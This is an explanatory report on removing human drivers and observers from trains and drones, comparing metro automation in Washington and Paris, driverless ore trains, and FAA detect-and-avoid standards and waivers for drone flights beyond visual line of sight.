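In spring 2026 Metro hosted engineers from Honolulu, Copenhagen, London and Madrid, who reviewed its planning. They supported the aim of GoA4 and starting with the Red Line. They also recommended that Metro estimate the cost of platform doors for all 27 stations, check whether existing equipment, such as its cars, is reliable enough, and work out what new jobs the line would create. The safety case is still to come. Metro expects to hire an independent safety assessor in summer 2027 and to finish describing how the line will operate that November.

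Metro's first outside approvals are likely to come from the environmental and historic-preservation reviews required for the federal funds it wants. It expects the platform doors to be the slowest part. Metro's stations are well-known architecture, and the doors would replace the granite edge and its flashing lights. The safety decision would come later, under the certification process that governed automatic driving.

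The main union, which represents about 8,500 WMATA employees, opposes the plan. Its spokesman told Ryan (2026), in *Metro board to vote on plan to fully automate Red Line*, that Metro should first deal with roughly $15 billion in repairs it had already identified. He acknowledged that the union was worried about jobs but said it was also worried about passengers' safety without a human operator. The argument about repairs has some force, because poor maintenance of automatic equipment killed people in 2009. But it also applies to trains with drivers, and new signalling would replace some of the oldest equipment.

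### Paris Line 1: removing drivers from a working line

Washington has not yet removed drivers from any of its trains. Paris removed them from Line 1, its oldest metro line and one of its busiest, without closing it for a long period. Trains there had driven themselves with a driver in the cab since the early 1970s, so the conversion started from GoA2, as Washington's would.

French law requires a safety file for any new urban rail system and any substantial modification of an existing one. An approved independent body assesses the file, a specialist state agency advises on it, and the prefect, who represents the national government locally, decides whether service may begin.

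The operator, RATP, installed platform doors first, mostly at night, while the trains still had drivers. This protected passengers sooner and let staff find faults in the doors before driverless trains depended on them. RATP also replaced the signalling and built a new control centre.

The first trains without drivers entered passenger service in November 2011. For about 13 months they shared the line with driven trains, which RATP gradually replaced until the last one left in December 2012. Mixing the two created its own hazards, because controllers had to manage both kinds of train at once and the signalling had to keep them apart when only some had a driver watching the track. But RATP could build up experience with a few driverless trains at a time and still had driven trains to fall back on.

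Line 4 was converted in a similar way. Its first driverless trains ran in 2022, and the last driven ones were gone by the beginning of 2024. Madrid expects to move from GoA2 to GoA4 by July 2027, according to WMATA.

In Paris, RATP fitted the platform doors before it removed the drivers. If it had removed the drivers first, nobody would have been watching the platform edge until the doors were in place. Fitting the doors first also made each step easier to justify, because by the time the drivers left, equipment that had already run in daily service was doing most of their work.

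### Rio Tinto's ore trains

The mining company Rio Tinto runs heavy trains without drivers in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia. The trains carry iron ore from inland mines to ports, and staff in Perth, about 1,500 kilometers away, supervise them.

Rio Tinto also began with drivers on board, who watched as its trains ran in automatic mode from early 2017. That October, a train completed a test run of nearly 100 kilometers with nobody on it. Australia's national rail safety regulator approved the operation in May 2018. In July, a train made the first regular delivery, carrying about 28,000 tonnes of ore some 280 kilometers.

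The safety case is easier to make here than on a metro. The trains carry no passengers, so nobody has to watch the doors or lead an evacuation. Few people live near the line, which mostly carries the company's own traffic. The railway does cross public roads, and Rio Tinto improved those crossings and fitted them with cameras. A train of that weight needs more than a kilometer to stop, so a driver who saw a truck stuck on a crossing could often do little except sound the horn. Removing the driver therefore reduces safety less than it would on a line where trains can stop quickly.

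In May 2024 one of the automatic ore trains ran into stationary wagons on the line, and locomotives and wagons derailed. Nobody was hurt, and the main losses were equipment and time, but a similar collision on a metro would be a disaster. Approval of the ore trains is therefore weak evidence for approving driverless passenger trains, although passenger railways could copy the long period in which drivers watched the automatic system.

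### Open main lines

Like the Pilbara railways, main lines have level crossings and trains that take a long distance to stop, but they also carry passengers, pass through towns and mix trains from many companies. Platform doors are hard to use where trains differ in length and door position, and the track cannot all be fenced off, so a train without a driver needs another way to watch the track ahead.

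The EU's technical specification for train control, revised in 2023, covers automatic driving only up to GoA2, as do EUG's agreed requirements. Under Regulation 402/2013, an operator that wants to go further can accept a risk by following a code of practice, comparing its system with a similar one, or explicitly estimating the risk. No settled code of practice exists, and few passenger lines are comparable, so the operator has to rely mainly on an explicit estimate.

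The estimate is hard to make for the equipment most likely to watch the track, a camera or laser scanner with software that learned from examples to recognise people and objects. Engineers can check conventional signalling software against a written specification, but nobody can write a complete specification of what a person on the track looks like in fog, at night, or half hidden behind a bush. How learned software behaves depends on its training examples, and engineers cannot tell by reading the program which situations it will get wrong.

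Conventional signalling also fails safely. If a track circuit loses power, the signal turns red. But a detector that misses a child reports a clear track. The train then receives positive confirmation that it may move, so the safeguard that British guidance relies on does not stop it.

Testing alone cannot easily fill the gap. If a system runs for *T* hours without a dangerous failure, its failure rate is, with 95 percent confidence, no more than about 3/*T* per hour. Under the EU method, an operator need not reduce a technical risk further once it has shown that a failure which could lead directly to a disaster occurs at most once in a billion operating hours. Showing this from operation alone would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years for a thousand trains running day and night. For accidents that would typically kill only a very few people, the limit is once in ten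 million hours, which the same trains could demonstrate in about three and a half years. An operator could argue for an even less strict target, because a fault in obstacle detection causes harm only when there is an obstacle on the track. But every significant software update would weaken the evidence from earlier running.

Supporters of automation find the railways' caution excessive. In an Associated Press article republished by Fortune, Baruch Feigenbaum of the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, said that a road vehicle should be much harder to automate than a train on fixed rails because obstacles come at it from all sides. Companies such as Waymo already carry passengers on public roads without a driver, so learned perception can work well enough to replace the driver in some vehicles. But a car in a city can stop within tens of meters and steer around obstacles, while a fast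 train may need a kilometer or more to stop. The train's detector has to recognise a small object at that distance and be right almost every time, since each false alarm means an emergency stop with passengers on board.

Railways can meanwhile restrict where trains run without a driver. On a suburban line in Hamburg, trains have driven themselves with a driver in the cab since 2021, and at Bergedorf station they reverse with no passengers or driver on board. The manoeuvre is short and slow, so the train can stop quickly and its detectors don't need a long range.

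An operator could also run the new detectors on trains that still have drivers. Each time the driver brakes for something the detector missed, or the detector picks up something the driver overlooked, the operator learns how the two compare on its own line. The record would have to cover enough winters, floods and trespassers to include the rare cases, and drivers would have to keep watching the track themselves rather than rely on the screen.

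## What a drone pilot's or observer's eyesight does, and what can replace it

The US drone rules contain a task list of their own, much shorter than the one for trains. Section 107.31 of eCFR's *Part 107* (2016) sets out what a person must be able to tell by watching a small drone throughout its flight, with no aid except glasses or contact lenses:

- where the drone is;
- its attitude (how it is tilted and which way it points), altitude and direction of flight;
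- whether there are other aircraft or hazards in the airspace;
- whether the drone is endangering anyone's life or property.

### What a person has to see

A pilot who sees only a speck knows roughly where the drone is, but has to make out its shape to tell its orientation. *Towards a Quantitative Approach for Determining DAA System Risk Ratio* (Ellis and Borshchova, 2023) draws on models of human sight in which people are unlikely to see anything that covers less than one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree). They are likely to notice an object that covers more than ten, but may not recognize it. A drone 30 centimeters across covers one arcminute at about a kilometer and ten at about 100 meters, so its pilot could still see it at distances much too great to tell which way it was facing.

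Watching for other aircraft is the task that drone pilots most easily neglect. The FAA's *There's More to VLOS Than Meets the Eye* reports at least 17 confirmed or probable collisions between drones and airplanes, helicopters or balloons since 2017. Most involved helicopters, mainly below 500 feet (about 150 meters). FAA inspectors found that none of the drone pilots had complied with the visual-line-of-sight rule, even those who thought they had. Some had not been watching the airspace, and others had overestimated how well they could see and avoid a low-flying aircraft.

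This is weaker evidence for the rule than it looks. Inspectors who know that a drone hit a helicopter will readily conclude that its pilot was not watching properly, and the count leaves out pilots who complied and had no accident. But the evidence does show that a pilot can keep the drone in view for the whole flight and still miss a helicopter coming from behind a hill.

The FAA advises drone pilots to fly where they can see down to the horizon for at least half a mile in every direction. It cites a US Navy study in which an undistracted pilot took 12.5 seconds on average to react to another aircraft. A helicopter flying at 115 miles per hour covers about 0.4 miles in that time (the FAA says half a mile), before the drone has begun to get out of the way.

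If a pilot uses a visual observer, section 107.33 requires the two to stay in effective communication, scan the airspace together and track the drone by direct sight. The observer can do the watching while the pilot looks at a screen, but the pilot, and anyone else handling the controls, must still be able to see the drone. Under the ordinary rules, then, adding an observer doesn't let the drone fly farther away.

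### Four kinds of flight beyond sight

The FAA uses the term "beyond visual line of sight" (BVLOS) for any flight that does not comply with section 107.31 as written, even if somebody has the drone in view the whole time. Its guidance on waivers distinguishes four kinds of BVLOS flight.

| Kind of flight | What people still do by eye | What the operator has to replace |
|---|---|---|
| An object blocks the view, as when the drone flies behind a building | Watch the part of the sky that the object does not hide | Sight of the drone, and of people and aircraft hidden by the object |
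| A chain of observers, as around a large field | Watch the drone and the sky, taking turns | The pilot's own continuous view |
| People watch only the airspace | Look for other aircraft | Sight of the drone, and of what is beneath it |
| Technology detects other aircraft | Possibly nothing | Potentially every task in section 107.31 |

A drone flying behind a building is still close enough that the pilot could see it if the building were not there. The operator loses little more than the direct view. The drone's instruments can show its position and orientation but not whether someone has walked out of the building's back door, so the operator also needs a way to keep that area clear.

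With a chain of observers, people still do everything on the list, but the person who sees a hazard may not be able to steer the drone away from it. In one FAA example, the pilot controls the drone from a different part of the country. A second certified pilot at the site does the pre-flight checks as pilot in command, hands over command, and then watches the drone as an observer. If their phone connection failed, the observer could see a collision coming and have no way to prevent it.

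The FAA's description of flights where people watch only the airspace appears to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it has nobody watching for traffic, but the FAA then explains that the method relies on human vision to detect other aircraft. The FAA presumably means that people watch the sky while nobody can see the drone. If an aircraft appears, the drone stops operating until the aircraft has left. On that reading, the FAA also seems to expect the observers to still judge danger to people on the ground, though it is hard to understand how they could do so without seeing the drone.

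A sensor that detects other aircraft replaces only one function of the pilot's or observer's eyesight. For every flight beyond sight, the FAA also asks how the pilot will know the drone's altitude, attitude and movement, avoid people and structures on the ground, and learn that the drone is malfunctioning.

Most of these substitutes for eyesight depend on radio. If the radio link fails, a pilot watching the drone directly can still see where it is going, but a pilot relying on a screen can lose both control of the drone and track of where it is. The FAA therefore does not want safety-critical messages sent over devices that US communications rules require to accept interference from others. It regards both the sensor data that reveals a plane and the command to turn away from it as safety-critical.

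### How far away an observer can protect a drone

According to earlier research and waivers that the FAA draws on, people generally spot an aircraft heading towards them at 1.5 statute miles (2.4 kilometers) and one on a crossing path at 2 to 2.5 miles. The FAA has used 2 miles as a blended figure, and the Saint Louis waiver required observers to cover that distance.

These are typical distances, and an observer may notice an aircraft much later. Underhill, Maki and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model*, used a formula for how quickly a pilot in a cockpit spots another aircraft:

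λ = β × (A / r²) × e^(−3r/R)

Here λ is the rate of spotting, β measures how effectively the pilot searches, A is the visible area of the other aircraft, r is its distance, and R is how far the pilot can see in the prevailing weather. (The 3 is rounded from 2.996.) If visibility is 3 miles, the minimum for flights under Part 107, the rate rises about eightfold as an aircraft comes in from 1.5 miles to 0.75. The aircraft looks four times as large, and there is less haze in the way, which roughly doubles the rate again. But at 120 knots (138 miles per hour), an aircraft 0.75 miles away is only about 20 seconds from the pilot.

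An applicant who wants to use observers has to show that they can give the pilot enough warning. The FAA's method adds up the time needed for four things:

1. The observer identifies the aircraft, works out where it is heading and tells the pilot, which takes at least 10 to 20 seconds in most studies.
2. The pilot decides whether to avoid it, and how.
3. The pilot enters the command.
4. The drone completes the manoeuvre, for example by landing.

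In the FAA's example, these take a total of 30 seconds. The other aircraft flies at 120 knots, about the average speed below 400 feet in uncontrolled airspace. A knot is one nautical mile per hour, so the aircraft covers 120 × 30 / 3,600 = 1 nautical mile in that time.

In the worst case, the approaching aircraft comes from the far side of the drone and reaches the drone before it reaches the observer. The FAA therefore subtracts the 1 nautical mile from a detection distance of 1.5 nautical miles and concludes that the drone may be up to 0.5 nautical miles from the observer.

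The example's arithmetic is correct, but it uses the wrong unit. Earlier in the same guidance, the FAA gives the detection distance as 1.5 *statute* miles, which is only 1.3 nautical miles. That leaves 0.3 nautical miles, or about 560 meters instead of 930, and cuts the area one observer can cover by nearly two-thirds. If an operator followed the example and let the drone fly 0.5 nautical miles away, an aircraft spotted at 1.3 nautical miles would reach it in 24 seconds, six seconds too soon.

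The corrected figure assumes an aircraft flying at 120 knots. That is an average, so many aircraft fly faster, and one flying at 150 knots would leave only about 100 meters. The drone's descent rate can matter more. A drone descending at 10 feet (3 meters) per second needs 40 seconds to land from 400 feet, and in that time an aircraft at 120 knots covers 1.33 nautical miles. No position would then be safe, however quickly the observer and pilot reacted. The operator would have to fly lower or find a quicker escape than landing.

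### Sensors that find other aircraft

The US Congress's audit office reviewed the main sensors used for detect and avoid in GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026).

The most common source of information is a signal that other aircraft send out, which a receiver on the drone or on the ground picks up. Under a system called ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), an aircraft works out its position by GPS and broadcasts it at least once a second, with its altitude and velocity. Drone companies told GAO that they could detect aircraft far enough away to avoid them, and that the velocity data helped them decide how to avoid them. By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond sight, and most of them relied on these receivers.

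A receiver cannot detect an aircraft that broadcasts nothing. US rules require broadcasting equipment only in certain airspace, and exempt aircraft built without an electrical system, such as gliders and balloons. Crop dusters and some helicopters also fly without it, often at the same heights as drones. Some military and law enforcement flights may switch it off. Hills can block the signal at low altitude, and GPS jamming can disable the method. Drones are generally not allowed to broadcast this way, partly because so many of them could saturate the frequency. A receiver therefore doesn't help one drone find another.

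Cameras can find aircraft that don't broadcast their position. An operator can mount several on the drone or on a tripod to look in every direction at once, which no observer can do. One manufacturer told GAO that cameras could spot hard-to-see aircraft better than an observer. But cameras can mistake birds for aircraft, and clouds may hide aircraft from them.

Microphones pick up the sound of engines and propellers, and software compares it with a library of known aircraft to identify the type and its rough direction. This works best in quiet, remote places, because wind or a nearby highway can drown out the sound. Drone pilots already try to detect aircraft by ear. According to the FAA, they often assume they will hear a helicopter well before they see it, and are surprised when one suddenly appears.

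Ground radar sends out a radio signal and detects its reflection from an aircraft, so it works day and night. But its range can be short and it is hard to move, which limits the drone to one area. That may suit a police department covering a single town better than a company inspecting a long pipeline.

Groups representing private pilots want drones to combine an ADS-B receiver with one of the other sensors. This would detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position and give the operator a backup if GPS failed. One drone company objected that the extra equipment adds weight, and that a heavier drone does more damage if it hits an aircraft. This is less of a concern when the sensor is on the ground.

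Even a perfect sensor is of little use on a drone that cannot change its route in flight. With most of these technologies the operator still has to steer the drone away from other aircraft, but some drones have software that does this automatically, which saves the seconds that an observer needs to report and a pilot needs to decide. The FAA judges the whole system by whether the drone stayed well clear once the manoeuvre was over.

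Small drones must currently yield to every other aircraft, but the FAA has also proposed changing this. Under the proposed Part 108, as Ryan reported, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would in some circumstances have to yield to drones, though not near airports or over the most densely populated areas. Their pilots would then have to spot the drones, but small drones are typically too small for pilots of crewed aircraft to see, according to ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024), a study by an FAA-funded group of universities. The FAA plans to define a cheap portable beacon that would let these pilots keep their right of way, so the proposal works best if most of them carry one.

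### Why the FAA scores silent aircraft separately

FAA evaluators separately measure how well a system handles aircraft that broadcast their position and aircraft that don't. An average of the two can hide a complete failure on one, as the following invented figures show.

| System | Detects broadcasting aircraft | Detects silent aircraft | Average if 90% of traffic broadcasts | Average if 50% broadcasts |
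|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-B receiver only | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Ground radar only | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |

Where nine aircraft in ten broadcast, the receiver has the better average detection rate, although it would miss every crop duster. If the operator moves to farmland where only half the aircraft broadcast, the receiver's average drops to 50 percent with no change in the equipment. The average depends as much on the local traffic as on the system, and the operator may not know well what share of the local aircraft broadcast, because those that don't are the hardest to count.

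If the receiver is scored separately on aircraft that broadcast their position and on silent aircraft that don't, the operator can see that it needs another way to detect the silent ones. An observer watching the sky can see both kinds, so an operator who replaces observers with a receiver alone loses all protection against silent aircraft.

### The risk ratio

Detection rates leave out whether the drone got out of the way in time. Engineers therefore use the risk ratio, which is the collision risk with a detect-and-avoid system divided by the risk without it. Actual collisions are too rare to count, so they usually count near mid-air collisions. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) gives the standard definition: two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The formula that Underhill and colleagues used for pilots' eyesight takes this form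 for a drone:

risk ratio = (chance of a near-collision with the system) / (chance of a near-collision without it)

Both chances refer to the same set of encounters. For example, if 100 of 1,000 simulated encounters end in a near-collision when the drone takes no action, and 30 do when the system is switched on, the risk ratio is 30 / 100 = 0.30. A perfect system scores 0, and one that makes no difference scores 1.

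In its guidance, the FAA confusingly describes the ratio as the number of collisions avoided divided by the total number of encounters, but says that lower is better and 0 is perfect. By that wording, the system above would score 70 / 1,000 = 0.07, and a system that prevented no collisions would get a perfect 0. Lower scores are better only under the standard definition.

The FAA accepts a standard from the standards body ASTM as one way to show that a system performs well enough. According to Underhill and colleagues, the 2020 edition set a limit of 0.30 for near-collisions with "silent" aircraft, those that do not broadcast, which means a system must reduce these near-collisions by at least 70 percent. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) gives a target of 0.18 for aircraft that report their position, which means a reduction of at least 82 percent. ASTM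 sets a separate limit for how often the drone fails to stay "well clear" of other aircraft, which means staying outside a larger zone than the one for near-collisions. ASSURE gives that limit as 0.5 for silent aircraft.

These limits may change, because ASTM plans to review them against recent research, including work by Underhill and colleagues, in its *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements*.

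Systems with the same risk ratio can behave quite differently. Another system could score 0.30 if it prevented 75 of the 100 near-collisions but caused five new ones by turning the drone into the path of aircraft that would have missed it. Underhill and colleagues calculate these induced near-collisions separately. A few are expected, but a large number suggests that the avoidance software creates a hazard in certain situations.

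A sensor's field of view limits how low a risk ratio it can achieve. Ellis and Borshchova considered a hovering drone, which other aircraft may approach from any side. Even a sensor with unlimited range would need to cover 324 of the 360 degrees to reach a risk ratio of 0.1, because the drone can avoid only the aircraft its sensor detects. By the same reasoning, a camera with a 60-degree view could not get below 0.83. A faster drone can use a narrower view because it meets more aircraft head-on, but its sensor needs a longer range to give it time to turn.

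A risk ratio therefore applies only to a particular combination of drone, sensor and airspace. After flight tests of three sensors, NRC Canada's *Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023* (2024) concluded that each new combination would need its own assessment. Flight tests are costly, so developers use a limited number to check their computer models, then use the models to simulate many more encounters. A guide from ASTM (2026) describes this approach. An operator who moves an approved sensor to a slower drone, or to airspace with faster traffic, cannot assume the old risk ratio still holds.

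A good score also doesn't cover everything an observer does. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025) aims to meet the intent of the rule that pilots see and avoid one another, but it leaves out birds, weather, terrain and obstacles. A drone could meet every limit in the standard and still fly into a crane that an observer would have pointed out.

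### Flying close to structures

Some operators propose keeping the drone beside a power line, a building or a row of trees, where other aircraft seldom fly. The FAA calls this masking or shadowing and treats it as a way to encounter fewer aircraft, but does not accept it as a way to detect or avoid them.

The difference becomes clear when the risk is split into parts:

near-collisions per hour = encounters per hour × chance of a near-collision in each encounter × risk ratio

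Suppose, using invented figures, that a drone in open airspace meets another aircraft once every 100 hours, and that one encounter in ten becomes a near-collision if nothing prevents it. That is 10 near-collisions in 10,000 hours. A detect-and-avoid system with a risk ratio of 0.30 would reduce them to three. Keeping the drone beside a power line, where it meets aircraft a tenth as often, would reduce them to one without the system.

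People in other aircraft care about the total risk, which is lower where encounters are rare. The FAA wants a detection system as well because the right-of-way rule requires a small drone to yield to every aircraft it meets, however rarely that happens. Underhill and colleagues likewise argue that safety requirements should not rest solely on estimated encounter rates. A helicopter crew inspecting that power line is no safer because few other helicopters come there, and without a detection system on the drone, their risk ratio is still 1.

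The encounter rate is also easy to get wrong. A yearly average would badly understate the risk in the week when the utility sends out its helicopters.

The FAA lets an applicant who flies close to structures ask to meet a lower standard of detect and avoid, but the applicant has to show that the drone will stay within the stated distance at all times, including in an emergency. Many drones climb and fly straight home when they lose their control link. A drone flying beside a power line would then leave the protection of the line just when its pilot could no longer steer it away from other aircraft.

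## How the FAA permits flights beyond visual line of sight

An operator with a substitute for a pilot's eyesight still needs the FAA's permission to rely on it. For small drones, that permission is usually a waiver of section 107.31, which requires that somebody be able to see the drone. Under eCFR's *§ 107.200 Waiver policy and requirements*, the FAA may issue a waiver if it finds that the proposed flights "can safely be conducted under the terms of that certificate of waiver".

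The FAA judges the flights and the waiver's conditions together. It may add limits the applicant did not suggest, so it can accept a plan it would have refused as submitted. The test does not define "safely", and applicants have often misjudged how much evidence the FAA wants.

### What a waiver can cover

The FAA can waive only the ten rules listed in eCFR's *§ 107.205 List of regulations subject to waiver*, which include those on line of sight, observers, height and flying several drones at once. An operator who needs relief from any other Part 107 rule has to petition for an exemption, which is a separate legal permission.

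The FAA also cannot waive the line-of-sight rule for an operator who carries other people's goods for pay. Part 107 allows small drones to make paid deliveries within a single state, but the pilot must keep the drone in sight, which rules out most deliveries to homes. Companies such as Wing and Zipline therefore hold air carrier certificates under Part 135, the rules that charter airlines follow, and exemptions from requirements that assume a pilot on board. A pipeline company that surveys its own line can use a waiver because it carries nothing for customers.

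### From application to decision

Applicants fill in an online form. The FAA's *Part 107 Waivers* sets out the questions, which cover where and how high the drone will fly, what lies beneath it, how the operator will keep it inside the planned area, and whether the pilot can end the flight immediately. The FAA also asks for the minimum number of people the operator will use, how much experience the pilot will have, and how the operator will train and test everyone.

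The applicant must identify the hazards. If an application names none and proposes no mitigations, the FAA will reject it for lack of information. The FAA aims to decide within 90 days. It may send questions before then, and it cancels the application if the applicant does not answer within 30 days.

A good operations manual helps an applicant, but the FAA does not approve manuals under Part 107. It also does not evaluate a drone or its software unless the manufacturer seeks a type certificate, the FAA's approval of an aircraft design. For most waivers, the FAA judges the operator's argument and the surroundings of the flight rather than the drone, which helps explain why so many of a waiver's conditions concern where the drone flies.

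Evaluators also have to word the waiver carefully. It permits flight beyond the sight of the pilot "or" the observer if someone will still be able to see the drone, and beyond the sight of the pilot "and" the observer if no one will. An operator who misread "or" as "and" could fly without observers the FAA was relying on.

### How the proof rises with the risk

The FAA generally considers a flight less risky the farther it is from people, other people's property and controlled airspace, where air traffic controllers manage flights. For low-risk tests at a particular location, the applicant's own statement and data may be enough to show that a detect-and-avoid system works. For medium-risk flights, the applicant should have a third party validate the system and should meet an industry standard. For high-risk flights, the FAA may require both the drone and the detect-and-avoid system to be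 certified, either by the FAA or by a foreign authority whose certificates it recognises.

The FAA could therefore accept a sensor on its maker's figures for flights over a fenced farm, but require certification for the same sensor over a suburb. The guidance sets no numerical thresholds between low, medium and high risk, so much depends on the evaluator, and an applicant cannot be sure in advance whether to pay for outside tests.

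This guidance seems to date from 2021, because it describes rule changes of January that year as recent. It says the FAA had not yet found any technology good enough to detect and avoid other aircraft under a waiver, except in test cases. That is out of date, because GAO's 2026 review found that the FAA had approved cameras, microphones and radar for at least one operator each.

### American Robotics takes the pilot off the site

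American Robotics, a Massachusetts company, makes a drone called the Scout that is kept in a box in a field. The box charges the drone, processes its data and opens its roof for each flight. The company wanted to leave the drone there for long periods with no pilot nearby.

By 2020 the Scout drone's operator had two waivers, numbered 107W-2019-05256 and 107W-2020-01574, that let it fly the drone out of the pilot's sight. According to the FAA's *Partial Grant of Exemption*, both still required a pilot at the site to assess the drone and its surroundings before each flight. Sections 107.15 and 107.49 require a pilot to check that the drone is in a safe condition and to consider the weather, the airspace, and the people and hazards on the ground. Neither section is on the list of rules the FAA can waive.

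In September 2019 the company petitioned for an exemption from the wrong rules, most of them written for aircraft with people on board, including one on fuel reserves and another on keeping a flight manual in the aircraft. The FAA turned down those requests because the rules did not apply to the Scout. It then treated the petition as a request for what the company needed, which was a new line-of-sight waiver and an exemption from the two pre-flight rules. It granted both on 14 January 2021, nearly 16 months after the petition. The company sent more information three times during that period, the last time a week before the decision.

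The exemption did not abolish the pre-flight checks, but allowed a pilot to do them from somewhere else:

1. The pilot confirms that the drone has passed an inspection within the past seven days.
2. Software checks the drone and its base for faults, and any failure delays the flight.
3. The pilot inspects the drone through the base's cameras and checks the weather, official flight notices and the planned route.
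4. The pilot approves the mission, the roof opens, and the pilot checks the drone's sensors before takeoff.

The FAA decided that these steps were enough to keep the flights from adversely affecting safety. Outsiders cannot easily check that conclusion because the company marked some of the supporting documents as proprietary. For instance, the published decision does not show how often the cameras would miss a cracked propeller that a person holding the drone would notice.

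A ground-based acoustic sensor replaced human observers in detecting nearby aircraft. The Scout had to stay within 2 miles (3.2 kilometers) of the sensor and descend immediately if the system predicted that an aircraft would enter that circle. The company put the descent speed at more than 2.5 meters per second, so landing from 400 feet could take up to 49 seconds, during which an aircraft at 120 knots covers about 1.9 miles. For a drone at the edge of the circle to land before such an aircraft reached it, the system would have to trigger the descent while the aircraft was still almost 4 miles from the sensor. The company said the system detected aircraft at distances "well exceeding" 2 miles and submitted tests with low-flying aircraft in Nevada, but the decision gives no exact range.

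The FAA limited the risk by restricting where, when and why the Scout flew. It could fly only in daylight and good visibility, no higher than 400 feet, in uncontrolled airspace with light traffic. It had to stay over rural land with controlled access that the company's customers owned or controlled. The exemption covered research and development, crew training and market surveys, and ended on 31 January 2023.

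TNW's *US regulator approves first-ever fully autonomous commercial drone flights* (2021) made the permission sound broader than it was. A named pilot had to approve every flight and was responsible for all of it. Earlier permissions had required observers along the route or kept the drone close to structures, and the company claimed only that its drone could now operate without either restriction.

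American Robotics needed more than a substitute for the pilot's eyes to remove the pilot from the site, because the pilot also did the pre-flight check there. That check has its own section in the rules, so the FAA was unlikely to overlook it. A train driver's tasks are easier to miss when no rule lists them.

### Conditions, changes and expiry

The company's later waiver, the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2023), ran from 11 January 2023 to 31 January 2027 and had 36 conditions. It waived only the line-of-sight rule, so the ordinary height limit of 400 feet still applied. Under the FAA's 2021 reading of the rules, the company would still have needed an exemption to do its pre-flight checks remotely.

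The Scout could fly only at the locations in the application, and normally had to stay more than 2 nautical miles (3.7 kilometers) from any airport. The company could fly it closer if the airport's management agreed in writing and an observer with a clear view for at least 2 statute miles around became the main means of detecting other aircraft. The FAA accepted a sensor instead of an observer over farmland far from airports, but required an observer near airports, where more aircraft were likely to be flying low.

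Flights had to stop if the control link failed, the GPS signal weakened or another aircraft entered the area. The company had to train its pilots and document the training. Training flights, and the test flight required after any maintenance, had to follow the ordinary rules, with the drone in sight. The company also had to record every equipment fault and email the FAA a monthly record of every flight under the waiver.

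The company could replace a damaged part only with an identical one. Using any other part or changing the design required a new request. The FAA could cancel the waiver at any time, for example if it discovered an unforeseen safety problem.

American Robotics replaced a four-year waiver well before it expired. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2024) from February of that year set 39 conditions and was valid until January 2028. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2024) from December set 29 and was valid until the end of 2028. FAA documents name at least eight waivers for American Robotics, with numbers dating from 2019 to 2024. Other operators also replace their waivers early. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2026) for Carotene replaced one numbered in 2024 and lasts about 28 months.

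A company that keeps improving its drones will usually need a new FAA decision before its waiver expires, so the end date matters more for an operator who changes nothing. Air traffic near the site might grow, or people might build houses beside the field, and the conditions about parts and manuals would not require that operator to return to the FAA.

### Weak applications and slow answers

Many applicants have not reached the stage of negotiating conditions. The FAA found that many sent too little data or assessed the risks in non-standard ways, and it responded with long requests for information or outright rejection. It then paid a group of universities to find a better way of submitting and reviewing applications, and ASSURE's *A25* (2021) is the result.

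According to an FAA analysis, applications to fly beyond sight often needed more information on radio links, detect-and-avoid methods, weather tracking, and training. Applicants did not know what to include, or were unfamiliar with how aviation specialists present risk. An operator could therefore have a safe plan and still fail to get a waiver, because the FAA bases its decision on the argument it receives. The analysis does not show how many rejected plans were safe.

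Reviewers also struggled because every application took a different form. In 2018, an FAA webinar presented a process that would take no more than 30 days. ASSURE found that it could take longer, particularly for complex flights, and the FAA's current target is 90 days.

The researchers designed a set of standard forms for applicants and reviewers to share. They tested the forms against a successful application from the University of Alaska Fairbanks, a member of the research team, for flights beyond sight along the Trans-Alaska Pipeline. FAA specialists went through the forms with the researchers and found that they covered nearly everything the FAA wanted. But one application from a member of the team is a limited test, and the forms might work less well for an applicant with no aviation experience.

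The test unexpectedly showed that the Alaska team had left out most of the information about human error requested on the forms. The team considered this part of any professional operator's normal procedures, and the FAA's website limited how many documents it could upload. The FAA granted the waiver anyway. The omission seems unwise, because the pilot's mistakes matter more when observers are removed.

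ASSURE also noted that because approvals cover one place at a time, an operator who wants to fly at a new location has to repeat the process with data for that location. Industry asked the FAA for a method of calculating the risk of a low-altitude flight anywhere in the country, taking account of traffic, weather, population and terrain. The researchers listed the data such a method would need and the gaps in that data, but did not produce the method.

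The FAA has published examples of successful safety justifications, as a 2018 law required. GAO still recommended that the FAA look for ways to tell applicants more clearly how to meet its requirements, and the FAA agreed.

### Standard waivers for police and fire departments

Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows* reports that the FAA approved 809 Part 107 waivers in 2024, more than three times as many as in 2023, and that 203 of them were for flights beyond visual line of sight. The article presents these figures, which come from a trade association, as proof of a bottleneck, but they also show that the FAA is handling far more applications than before.

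DRONELIFE (2025) reported that a government audit counted 26,870 approvals for flights beyond sight in 2023, up from 1,229 in 2020. That total must include permissions other than Part 107 waivers, so it cannot be compared with the FAA's total of more than 1,000 waivers by December 2025.

The FAA has sped up permissions most for emergency services. In June 2023 it introduced a template for police and fire departments that send a drone ahead of their officers. DroneXL (2023) reported that this cut approval times from more than six months to a few days. Police1's *FAA announces drone waiver updates to enhance safety, expand operations* gives the same figures, but it is sponsored content by a retired fire chief who runs an association for public-safety drone users. The article also reports that police in Pearland, Texas, had received a test-case waiver to fly with detection technology and no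 observers.

The template later became a standard waiver, which the FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2025) explains. The FAA worked out the hazards and mitigations once, so it does not judge a new safety argument from each department. A department shows that it is eligible and agrees to operate on the FAA's terms. On the FAA checklist for a similar waiver under Part 107, the applicant initials each provision. The standard waiver lasts 48 months, encourages but does not require observers, and sets no maximum distance from the pilot.

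| | Low-altitude version | Higher version |
|---|---|---|
| Typical height limit | 200 feet | 400 feet |
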